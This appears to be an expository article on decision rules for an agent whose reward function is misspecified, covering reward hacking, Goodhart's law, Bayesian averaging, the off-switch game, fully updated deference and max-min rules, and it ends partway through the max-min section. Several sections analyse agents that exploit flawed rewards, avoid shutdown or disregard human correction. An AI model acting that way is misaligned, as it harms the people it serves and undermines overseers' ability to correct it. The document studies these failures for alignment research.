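# How an optimizer should act when it knows its objective is misspecified

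## The problem of a reward known to be approximate

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent using a reward, a function that gives each action, or its outcome, a numerical score. The agent learns or plans how to get high scores. Designers almost never have a function that measures exactly what they want, so they build a stand-in. For language models, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the stand-in is based on human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers automatically. All of these misjudge some answers. An agent that searches widely for a high score will tend to find the misjudged ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent raises its score at the expense of what the designers wanted.

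Better proxy rewards help, but there are reasons to doubt that they will ever be exact. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, and then measure in bits how much information a safe reward would need. If designers describe their wishes in a message of k bits, the resulting reward function can contain at most k bits of information about those wishes. In their model, a reward that scores outcomes and stays safe when a very capable agent maximizes it would need an impractically long message.

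Designers usually deal with flaws in a reward function by finding and fixing them, but the agent could also take flaws into account itself. An agent that knows its reward function is only an approximation could maximize it anyway, weigh several guesses at what the designers meant, prepare for the worst of those guesses, stay close to behaviour that people already trust, or hand the decision back to humans. A decision rule that protects against one kind of mistake in the reward may do nothing against another, so which rule makes sense depends on what the agent knows about how its reward goes wrong.

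### Actions, policies and two rewards

An action, a, is anything the agent can choose, such as a single reply to a user or a whole plan. A policy, π, gives the probability π(a) that the agent chooses each action. A policy that always chooses the same action gives it probability 1.

Two functions score the actions. The proxy reward, R(a), is the function that the agent has. The true reward, T(a), measures what the designers want, and nobody observes it. The reward error is the difference:

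e(a) = R(a) − T(a)

A positive error means the proxy overrates the action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines its "reward gap" with the same sign, but some other papers reverse it. If the error is never negative, the proxy never underrates an action, and the error amounts to a hidden penalty.

Under any policy, the average true reward equals the average proxy reward minus the average error. An agent can therefore raise its proxy score by finding better actions or by finding actions that the proxy overrates more, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

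Many of the cautious rules also need a reference policy, π₀: a way of acting that people already trust, such as imitation of human experts, or a language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The trust attaches to the policy as a whole. Some of the actions it occasionally takes may be terrible, and people put up with this because it takes them so rarely. The density ratio compares a new policy with the reference, action by action:

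w(a) = π(a) / π₀(a)

If w(a) is 5, the new policy takes the action five times as often as the reference policy does. The ratio matters because of a small piece of algebra. The average error under the new policy is

Σ π(a) e(a) = Σ π₀(a) w(a) e(a),

so each error counts as much as it did under the reference policy, times the density ratio. An error that did no harm while the action was rare does a great deal of harm once w(a) is large.

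To sum up in one number how far a policy has moved, one can average the logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that the new policy takes. This is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log w(a)

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite when the new policy takes an action that the reference policy never takes. Swapping its two arguments generally gives a different number. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, write the same quantity as the average of w log w under the reference distribution. The two forms are equal because π₀(a) w(a) is π(a).

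### Three plans

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Such an agent might have three plans. The ordinary plan is routine maintenance. The good plan repairs a known weak spot. The extreme plan cuts the outage count to almost zero by an untried method, and it might do so by wrecking something the count leaves out.

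| Plan | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward if the feared flaw is real | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 10 | −50 | 60 |

The flaw hardly matters under the reference policy. The average proxy reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.099 × 4 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.306. The hidden loss of 60 occurs once in a thousand choices, so it lowers the average true reward by 0.06, to 1.246.

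A plain maximizer compares rewards of 1, 4 and 10 and always picks the extreme plan. The density ratio of that plan is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, and the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The average hidden cost rises by the same factor of 1,000, from 0.06 to 60. The agent scores 10, so the designers get 10 − 60 = −50. The agent's suspicion that R is flawed doesn't change its choice, because it maximizes only R.

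The damage comes from the agent's skill at finding high scores, as Marklund and colleagues argue in general form. In the settings they consider, a policy that contains no information about the world or the designers' wishes is useless but harmless. A robot with an untrained network, for example, just falls over. A very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary function does much worse because it is competent enough to change the world around it. They also show that, under their conditions, limiting capability by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable, which leaves room for rules between imitation and full maximization.

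### Selecting for error when the errors average zero

The extreme plan has a large flaw that biases it in one direction. A proxy without such a bias is safer to maximize, but maximization still favours overrated actions.

Suppose two plans are both truly worth 0, and the proxy overrates or underrates each by 1, independently and with equal chance. The agent picks the plan with the higher score. That score is −1 only if both errors are negative, which has a one in four chance, and +1 otherwise. The chosen plan's average score is therefore ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5, although its true worth is 0. With three plans the average rises to 0.75, and with ten it is above 0.99. Choosing the highest score introduces this upward bias, even though each plan's score is right on average.

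*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart, replacing the 0.22 and 0.00 that the original paper reported because of a mistake in the simulation. The disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. When all the options are worth the same, the expected highest error is about 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.77 with sixteen.

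Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. If every score is equally noisy and the agent knows nothing else, the plan with the highest score is still the best pick, but the agent should expect it to be worth less than its score. Picking the highest score works badly when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose that one familiar plan is worth 1 and the agent measures it exactly, while twenty untried plans are worth 0 and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one of the twenty scores above 1, so the agent nearly always passes over the only plan worth anything.

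Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 test items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting, which left many bad candidates that could score well by luck. Yet the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat the keep-if-better rule over whole runs. This fits Gelman's reading, since the scores were badly inflated but a better way to choose was hard to find.

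These loops are an easy case in one respect, because their errors came from small samples and more test items removed most of them. A misspecified reward gives the same wrong number every time the agent consults it. If the agent scores the extreme plan again, it gets 10 again, so only information from outside the proxy can reveal the error.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

This kind of problem is known more broadly as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

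- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. This is the optimizer's curse again.
- Extremal: strong selection leads into situations unlike those in which people saw the proxy and the goal go together, such as wind speeds beyond what a gauge can measure.
- Causal: someone pushes the proxy up by a route that does not lead to the goal, as when a language model writes longer answers because good answers in the past happened to be long.
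- Adversarial: another agent with different aims manipulates the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The example of long answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also measures how far language models can optimize a proxy before true quality declines.

The feared flaw in the extreme plan is extremal, since the proxy is exactly right about 99.9 percent of what the reference policy does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A proxy that holds up under mild optimization may therefore break under stronger optimization, with little or no warning.

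The effect of optimizing an approximate reward depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form holds depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how quickly very large errors become rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, selecting actions with higher scores continues to serve the goal. For example, if the goal has variance 4 and the error is independent with variance 1, actions that score above some very high level m are truly worth about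 0.8 m on average, which is a fifth less than m but still very good.

In the other case, the goal has thin tails, the error has heavy ones, and large errors tend to fall on actions of low true worth. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge success, so the average true worth of the selected actions falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of the goal, the true reward only stops rising. To predict which of these results maximization will produce, an agent would have to know how its largest errors behave and which actions they fall on, and ordinary experience provides very little evidence about either.

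### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

An agent can be uncertain about its reward in several ways, and decision rules differ in which of them they can handle. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification* (2017), distinguish uncertainty within a model, uncertainty across models, and uncertainty about the models themselves. A model here is a probability distribution over what may happen. Applied to rewards, a model assigns probabilities to the possible true rewards of each action.

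Risk is the mildest condition, in which the agent has one model and trusts its probabilities. For example, engineers may have audited thousands of similar reward functions and know how often the flaw in the extreme plan occurs. The agent then knows how likely its own reward is to have the flaw, but not whether it does.

Under ambiguity, the agent has several models but doesn't know how probable each one is. For example, one auditor may be nearly certain that the reward has a particular flaw while another is nearly certain that it doesn't, and the agent has no basis for deciding how much weight to give each of them. It still assumes that one of them is right.

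Misspecification removes that assumption. Hansen and Marinacci describe it as "unknown flaws of approximating models". Both auditors may be wrong, and the good plan, which neither of them questioned, may have a defect that nobody has listed. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) studies decision makers who have a list of models, each supported by good reasons, and fear that none is correct. To represent this fear, the paper adds a larger collection of "unstructured" models, which nobody proposes as theories and which stand for the ways the listed models could be wrong.

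Ambiguity and misspecification can seem hard to distinguish, since the agent lacks probabilities in both cases. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, separates them by what the decision maker expects from further evidence. A decision maker who faces only ambiguity expects that enough evidence would single out one of the models already on the list, while one who fears misspecification does not assume this.

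People treat risk, ambiguity and misspecification differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) had 125 students bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €20. In the risk condition, the deck held either 25 or 75 percent black cards, with equal chances. In the ambiguity condition, it held one of those two proportions, with unknown chances. In the misspecification condition, it probably held one of them but possibly held some other proportion. (A second version used 0 and 100 percent.) On average, the students would give up 8.4 percent of their expected winnings to avoid ambiguity, and another 5.3 percent to avoid misspecification. Risk professionals showed a similar pattern. These results are evidence about human preferences and don't settle how much expected reward an AI agent should give up.

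### Knowing that the reward is wrong without knowing how

*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) describes a difficulty with misspecified statistical models that an agent with a misspecified reward also faces. A decision maker who knows precisely what is wrong with a model would obviously repair it, but if they allow for too many ways it could be wrong, there is little useful to say about the decision.

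If an agent knew about the hidden loss of 60, it would subtract it from the extreme plan's score and could then safely maximize the corrected reward. An agent that considered any error possible could not rank the three plans at all, because each of them, including routine maintenance, might conceal an unlimited loss.

The useful cases are those in which the agent knows something about its errors as a group but not individually. It might know a set of functions that contains the true reward, or how closely the proxy and true reward correlate in familiar situations. Demski and Garrabrant discuss another case, in which the agent has a trusted distribution over actions under which the average error stays below some limit. This requires no estimate of the error for any particular action.

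Suppose the agent knows only that the errors for the three plans are hidden costs, and that they average at most 0.06 under the reference policy. If the whole cost fell on the extreme plan, it could be as high as 0.06 / 0.001 = 60. If it fell on the good plan, it could be at most 0.06 / 0.099, or about 0.6, and on the ordinary plan at most about 0.07. A bound on the average error therefore tightly limits the error for plans the reference policy often picks, but hardly limits it for plans the policy rarely picks.

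Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate such a limit. Counting failures is not enough. Someone who inspected a thousand choices of the reference policy would still have a 37 percent chance of never seeing the extreme plan, and could then honestly report an average hidden cost of zero. A limit of 0.06 is therefore partly a measurement and partly a judgment about what a trusted policy might do in cases nobody has observed yet.

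## Averaging over the possible objectives

An agent that doubts its reward can list the true rewards it thinks possible, give each one a probability, and choose the policy with the highest expected true reward. This is the Bayesian answer, which treats ignorance about the goal like ignorance about any other fact. If the candidates are T₁, T₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent maximizes

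Σᵢ pᵢ Σₐ π(a) Tᵢ(a) = Σₐ π(a) T̄(a), where T̄(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢ(a).

The two sides are equal because the order of adding doesn't matter. The only reward function on the right is the average, T̄, so however unsure the agent is, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that T̄ was its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as well known, but point out that it holds only if the agent can't learn more about its reward.

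Suppose the agent with the three plans assigns a credence of 0.05 to the feared flaw. The extreme plan is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7 on average, and the good plan is worth 4 whether or not the flaw is real. The agent picks the extreme plan and accepts a one in twenty chance of −50. With credence p, the extreme plan is worth 10 − 60p on average, so the agent prefers the good plan only when p exceeds 0.1.

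Averaging is still better than choosing the most likely candidate. An agent that maximized only the most probable reward would stick with the extreme plan until its credence in the flaw passed 0.5. The averaging agent abandons it at 0.1 because the possible loss is so large. But it ignores the spread of outcomes, so it would be indifferent between this gamble and a plan worth exactly 7. If it thinks the proxy is as likely to overrate each plan by any given amount as to underrate it by that amount, the errors cancel, T̄ equals the proxy, and the agent maximizes the proxy as though it had no doubts.

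### The value of asking first

Doubt starts to matter when the agent can reduce it. Suppose the agent can ask the engineers whether the flaw is real, asking loses it nothing, and their answer is always right. It then carries out the extreme plan if the reward is sound and the good plan if it isn't, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. That is 2.7 more than it expects without asking, so it would be willing to ask even if asking lowered that average by up to 2.7.

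The value of the answer depends on how unsure the agent is. It is 54p for credences p below 0.1 and 6(1 − p) above, and it peaks at 5.4 at the break-even point. An agent with a credence of 0.001 values the answer at 0.054, so if the delay from asking would lose it 0.1, it goes ahead without asking. An overconfident agent therefore takes the risky plan without checking it first.

The value of the question also depends on how reliable the engineers are. If they give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, in either direction, the question is worth 1.86 instead of 2.7. If they are wrong more than about 32 percent of the time, a warning from them no longer lifts the agent's credence above 0.1, so the agent would carry out the extreme plan anyway.

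### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that a human can turn off. The agent has a plan and can act on it at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The agent's goal is whatever the human values, but only the human knows what that is. Games with this structure are called assistance games, also known in the technical literature as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

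Suppose the extreme plan is the only plan and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. A rational human blocks the plan exactly when it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, and the agent gains 2.5 by leaving the switch alone. The paper proves that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision to press the switch is evidence that the plan is harmful. If the switch tripped at random, it would provide no such evidence, and an agent that expected its plan to do good would have a reason to disable it.

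The argument weakens when humans make mistakes. An agent that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human, because any interruption could only be an error. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the agent's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

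σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the agent).

Responsiveness here means how much more likely the human is to allow the plan when the plan's value rises slightly. The agent defers more readily when it is unsure and the human is responsive, and less readily when it has a strong opinion and expects the human to overrule it often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the agent does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They also found that making the agent less sure than this, which designers might do for safety, reduces the good it does, and the reduction is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

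*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in an assistance game will obey a request to shut down. They include the human never requesting a shutdown needlessly and the agent knowing what the human has observed. Both are hard to meet with ordinary people. Obedience is also not always best for the human. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that infers their preferences well can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. Such an agent has reason to disobey more often as its inference improves.

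### Deference after the learning is over

The agent in the off-switch game defers because it expects to learn something from the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is that a capable agent could learn the same things by watching people, and would then have no further reason to obey them. No evidence could settle whatever doubt remained, so the agent would average over the objectives it still considered possible and act like an agent with a fixed goal.

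Suppose the agent has studied everything it can about the engineers, including their objections to the extreme plan, and its credence in the flaw is still 0.05. The engineers keep objecting, but the agent has already counted their objections as evidence, so it still values the extreme plan at 7 and the good plan at 4. If it can foresee reaching this point, it may also have a reason to avoid being shut down beforehand.

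Yudkowsky considers giving the agent doubt that it can never resolve. If human behaviour is unrelated to the right answer, the agent has no reason to defer to humans. If human behaviour is a decent compromise between the remaining candidates, the agent can probably find a better compromise itself. So beliefs that would keep the agent from coming to do without human advice also tend to remove its reason for following that advice.

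Ivan Vendrov has replied that updated deference is not a strong argument against building agents that are uncertain about their goals, though he allows that the approach may have other difficulties. Paul Christiano's comment on Vendrov's post traces the disagreement to whether designers can build a learning procedure that eventually reaches the right answer. They still need one because uncertainty does not by itself keep an agent open to correction once all the evidence is in. People who think they can build one have little to fear from a fully updated agent. Others want an agent that accepts correction because they expect the learning procedure to be wrong, and the off-switch argument doesn't give them such an agent.

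*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports the same conclusion. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and researchers commonly define this with five conditions. The paper proves that no single reward function makes a maximizer meet all five across a class of environments in which the agent can shut itself down or permanently replace its own rewards with a much higher constant. An averaging agent with nothing left to learn is such a maximizer, with T̄ as its single reward.

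### Treating the proxy as evidence

The Bayesian agent needs probabilities for its candidate objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) derives them from the proxy reward. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour there. The proxy is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations but weak evidence about what they want in others.

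The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose a proxy if an agent following it would earn a high true reward in the training environment. Each reward is a list of weights w on features of behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The probability of a candidate w, given the proxy, is then proportional to

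P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. It prevents a candidate from gaining probability just by giving high scores to everything. If two candidates assign the same scores to all behaviour in the training environment, the proxy can't favour either, and they keep their prior odds.

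In the power-grid example, suppose the designers tested their reward only in a simulator where the untried method was unavailable. A true reward with the hidden loss of 60 and one without it would have given identical results there, so the proxy's score of 10 for the extreme plan is no evidence that the plan is safe. If the agent initially assigned the hidden loss a probability of 0.5, that probability doesn't change. The extreme plan then has an expected value of 10 − 0.5 × 60 = −20, so the agent chooses the good plan.

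Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer forgets about lava, which was absent from the training maps (70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass) but covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that treated the proxy as the true objective drove into the lava more often than robots that used the method, even when the robots had no lava sensor and worked from 50 raw measurements. The task was harder when the proxy relied on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

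The robots were cautious because they drew a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst case, a form of the max-min rule. Averaging would not have made them avoid lava. The training maps contained no lava, so if the prior for its weight centres on zero, the posterior does too, and an averaging robot treats lava as harmless ground. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also pairs the inference with a preference for low-variance actions. A risk-averse robot avoids everything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note would include a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

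### Candidates that the prior leaves out

All of this assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior and a feasible way to update it approximately, but updating can't lead to a reward that the prior excludes. If the Lavaland robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those values would express what the designer wanted.

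In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), an agent chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of runs, a programming mistake flips the sign in the agent's formula, making it 2 + 52θ. The agent's beliefs about θ are correct, but under the faulty formula the risky path looks better for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can change the agent's choice.

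In 5 percent of runs the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no run yields more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give. A shutdown button makes no difference, because an agent with the faulty formula sees no reason to obey it. Hard-coding obedience to the button raises the achievable average to 0.9, but only if the agent can't get around it. The theorems about deference don't cover such cases, since they assume that the agent updates correctly. In the three-plan example, the corresponding agent would give the flaw a credence of exactly zero. It would place no value on the engineers' answer, because no answer could change its mind.

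Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts more generally that averaging makes it safe to optimize hard, because an average of several slightly wrong reward functions is usually another slightly wrong reward function. Even if the right function is on the list, the agent may sacrifice it completely to score higher on the others unless the right function's weight exceeds one half. Demski accepts that an agent can learn to correct estimates that have often been too high. That helps with the optimizer's curse, but not with extreme actions the agent has hardly ever observed.

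### Wrong models of human behaviour

An agent that learns goals by watching people also needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which studies this kind of inference, mostly uses three models. One assumes that people act optimally, another that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and the third that they balance reward against keeping their behaviour random. Nobody thinks any of these describes people exactly.

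*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, within the model in which better actions are exponentially likelier, an agent can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that other mistakes are much more serious. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Any mistake, however small, about how much people discount the future or how actions affect the world can produce an error of about 0.5.

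Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Over a whole path these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't affect anyone's choices. An observer therefore can't rule them out, however large they are. But if the person's real discount rate differs slightly from γ, the additions no longer cancel. The remainder is the small difference in discount rates multiplied by values of Φ that can be arbitrarily large, so it can outweigh the true reward.

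Skalse and Abate also showed that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can produce distances close to 1 if the model of behaviour is continuous. A person who slightly prefers one outcome to another behaves almost the same as a person with the opposite slight preference, so a little noise can make the agent infer the wrong preference.

These worst cases show that nobody can guarantee an accurate inference, but they don't show how often large errors would happen in practice. Still, more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the errors, because they concern what the agent believes after unlimited observation. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates to exclude the troublesome pairs of rewards, but then the designers have to be sure that they haven't excluded the true reward.

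### The case for a better prior

Stuart Armstrong has defended averaging against these objections, arguing that most of the trouble comes from leaving known uncertainty out of the prior. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he describes a robot that loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches its goal. Its designers forbid it to run over a baby, so it runs over vases instead. Armstrong argues that they should have presented the baby as one example of the things people value.

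In his example, the robot learns that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects and that crushing a valued object subtracts 10 from the total. It then takes a route that crushes two objects, so the expected total is −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. People also underestimate how much they will mind afterwards. They might say one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, when the real figure is one in three. A robot that notices the pattern can assume one in three from the start and choose a route that risks only one object.

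Armstrong replies to Demski that a candidate objective needs a weight above one half only if its value rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. People care about some things so much that losing them would be a disaster, and an agent whose prior includes such steep losses will protect those things at much lower weights. In the example of the three plans, a hidden loss of 60 changes the agent's choice at a credence of 0.1, and a hidden loss of 600 would change it at 0.01.

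He extends the argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. If someone has a good reason to prefer a worst-case rule, that reason is information about possible losses, so the agent can include it in the prior and weigh it against other gains. He sorts the things people might value into those that add up, those that are necessary for anything else to matter, and those that become disastrous below some level. He finds that the agent can tolerate somewhat wrong weights, but not putting a variable in the wrong group or leaving it out. One commenter adds a case in which an enemy chooses where to lay mines, so the driver has to plan against the worst layout because that is the one the enemy is looking for.

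This argument is strong for an ideal reasoner. The *AISC team report* from the 2023 AI Safety Camp agrees that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true reward should always maximize expected value, but warns that the agent's choice can be very sensitive to its prior. In the three-plan example, an agent with a credence of 0.09 chooses the extreme plan, while one with a credence of 0.11 chooses the good plan, which scores 54 points higher if the flaw is real. Wei Dai, commenting on the 2019 post, asked how the agent would discover a mistake that nobody had included as a possibility, such as a harmful kind of computation to which the designers had assigned a value of exactly zero. Armstrong acknowledged that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped.

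### Incomplete preferences

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) revisits the off-switch argument with less idealized humans. The agent learns from a record of the human's choices before deciding whether to defer. The paper proves that an agent always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human sometimes errs, the agent stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human values. A single best guess, which a standard neural network provides, is not enough. *The Veto Variable* makes a similar distinction and adds that the agent's model of humans has to be correct.

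Benavoli and colleagues also found a problem in how companies collect preferences for training language models. Annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when the answers are good in different ways and they can't compare them. An annotator who is forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An agent that interprets this inconsistency as carelessness has less reason to defer to people. They propose letting people decline to choose and having the agent learn several utility functions at once, so that it can represent options as incomparable.

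They don't use averaging for shutdown itself, because if the order to shut down is worth some finite amount, a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. Instead, they give the order absolute priority, so the agent first rules out any plan that evades a shutdown and then compares the remaining plans by their other merits.

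## Guarding against the worst objective in a set

An averaging agent needs a probability for every objective it considers possible, and a small change in one probability can reverse its choice. An agent that can't justify such precise probabilities could instead list the objectives it can't rule out and choose the policy whose worst result across the list is best. This is the max-min rule, and the list is its ambiguity set. Statisticians and economists developed the rule for unknown probabilities, and there is an extra difficulty in applying it to an unknown objective.

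### Two urns

The usual argument for the rule starts with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A person bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from urn A.

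No probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers urn A for a bet on black must think that black has a probability below one half in urn B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people make such choices deliberately and don't wish to follow the axioms behind expected utility. Looking only at the worst outcome doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

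The explanation in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, is that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. Suppose someone thinks that between 40 and 60 percent of the balls in urn B are black. A bet on either colour from urn B is then worth at least $40 on average, while a bet from urn A is worth $50. In general, the value of an act f is

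J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where the outcome of f depends on an unknown state of the world, u measures how good each outcome is, and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the states.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the ranking is complete and transitive, it has no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. The other two distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility.

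- Certainty independence: if someone prefers f to g, they still prefer it after mixing both acts, in the same proportion, with the same guaranteed outcome. Ordinary expected utility demands this for mixtures with any third act.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a random choice between them is at least as good as either.

The theory needs the weaker form of independence because mixing two bets can provide a hedge. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth only $40. Mixing a bet with a guaranteed outcome provides no such hedge, so it doesn't change the ranking.

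The theorem recovers the set C from a person's preferences, but it doesn't determine which set the designer of an agent should use. Most of the practical disagreement about the rule is about that choice.

### The least favourable prior

The max-min rule is closely related to Bayesian averaging. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald recommended minimizing the largest expected loss when no prior is available, and Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms imply this criterion. Hansen and Sargent describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy to raise the expected value and an imaginary opponent picks a prior to lower it. Under fairly general conditions, the value of the game is the same whichever of them moves first. If the opponent moves first, the agent knows the prior and can do no better than maximize expected value under it. A max-min policy is therefore also a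 best policy for a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior, the one under which the highest achievable expected value is lowest.

Suppose one auditor gives the feared flaw in the power-grid reward a credence of 0.02, another gives it 0.3, and the agent accepts any credence between them. The extreme plan is worth 10 − 60 × 0.3 = −8 in the worst case, so the agent chooses the good plan, which is worth 4 at any credence. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.3 would do the same. The agent drops the extreme plan once the highest credence in its set exceeds 0.1, whatever the lowest is. This is the same threshold as for averaging, applied to the most worried auditor's credence.

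Hansen and Sargent caution that a worst-case prior is not a confident statement of belief, since it depends on the utility function and the available options. They still think it is worth inspecting. If the agent acts as though a flaw is almost certain when engineers have nearly ruled it out, its set is probably too wide.

### Making the reward the unknown state

To apply the rule to a misspecified reward, the agent treats "which reward is true" as the unknown state. If 𝒯 is its ambiguity set of possible true rewards, it solves

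max over π, min over T in 𝒯, of Σ π(a) T(a).

The opponent now picks a reward function instead of a prior. In the three-plan example, it can choose between the proxy and the reward with the hidden loss of 60. The plans' worst scores are 1, 4 and −50, so the agent takes the good plan, which has the 4.

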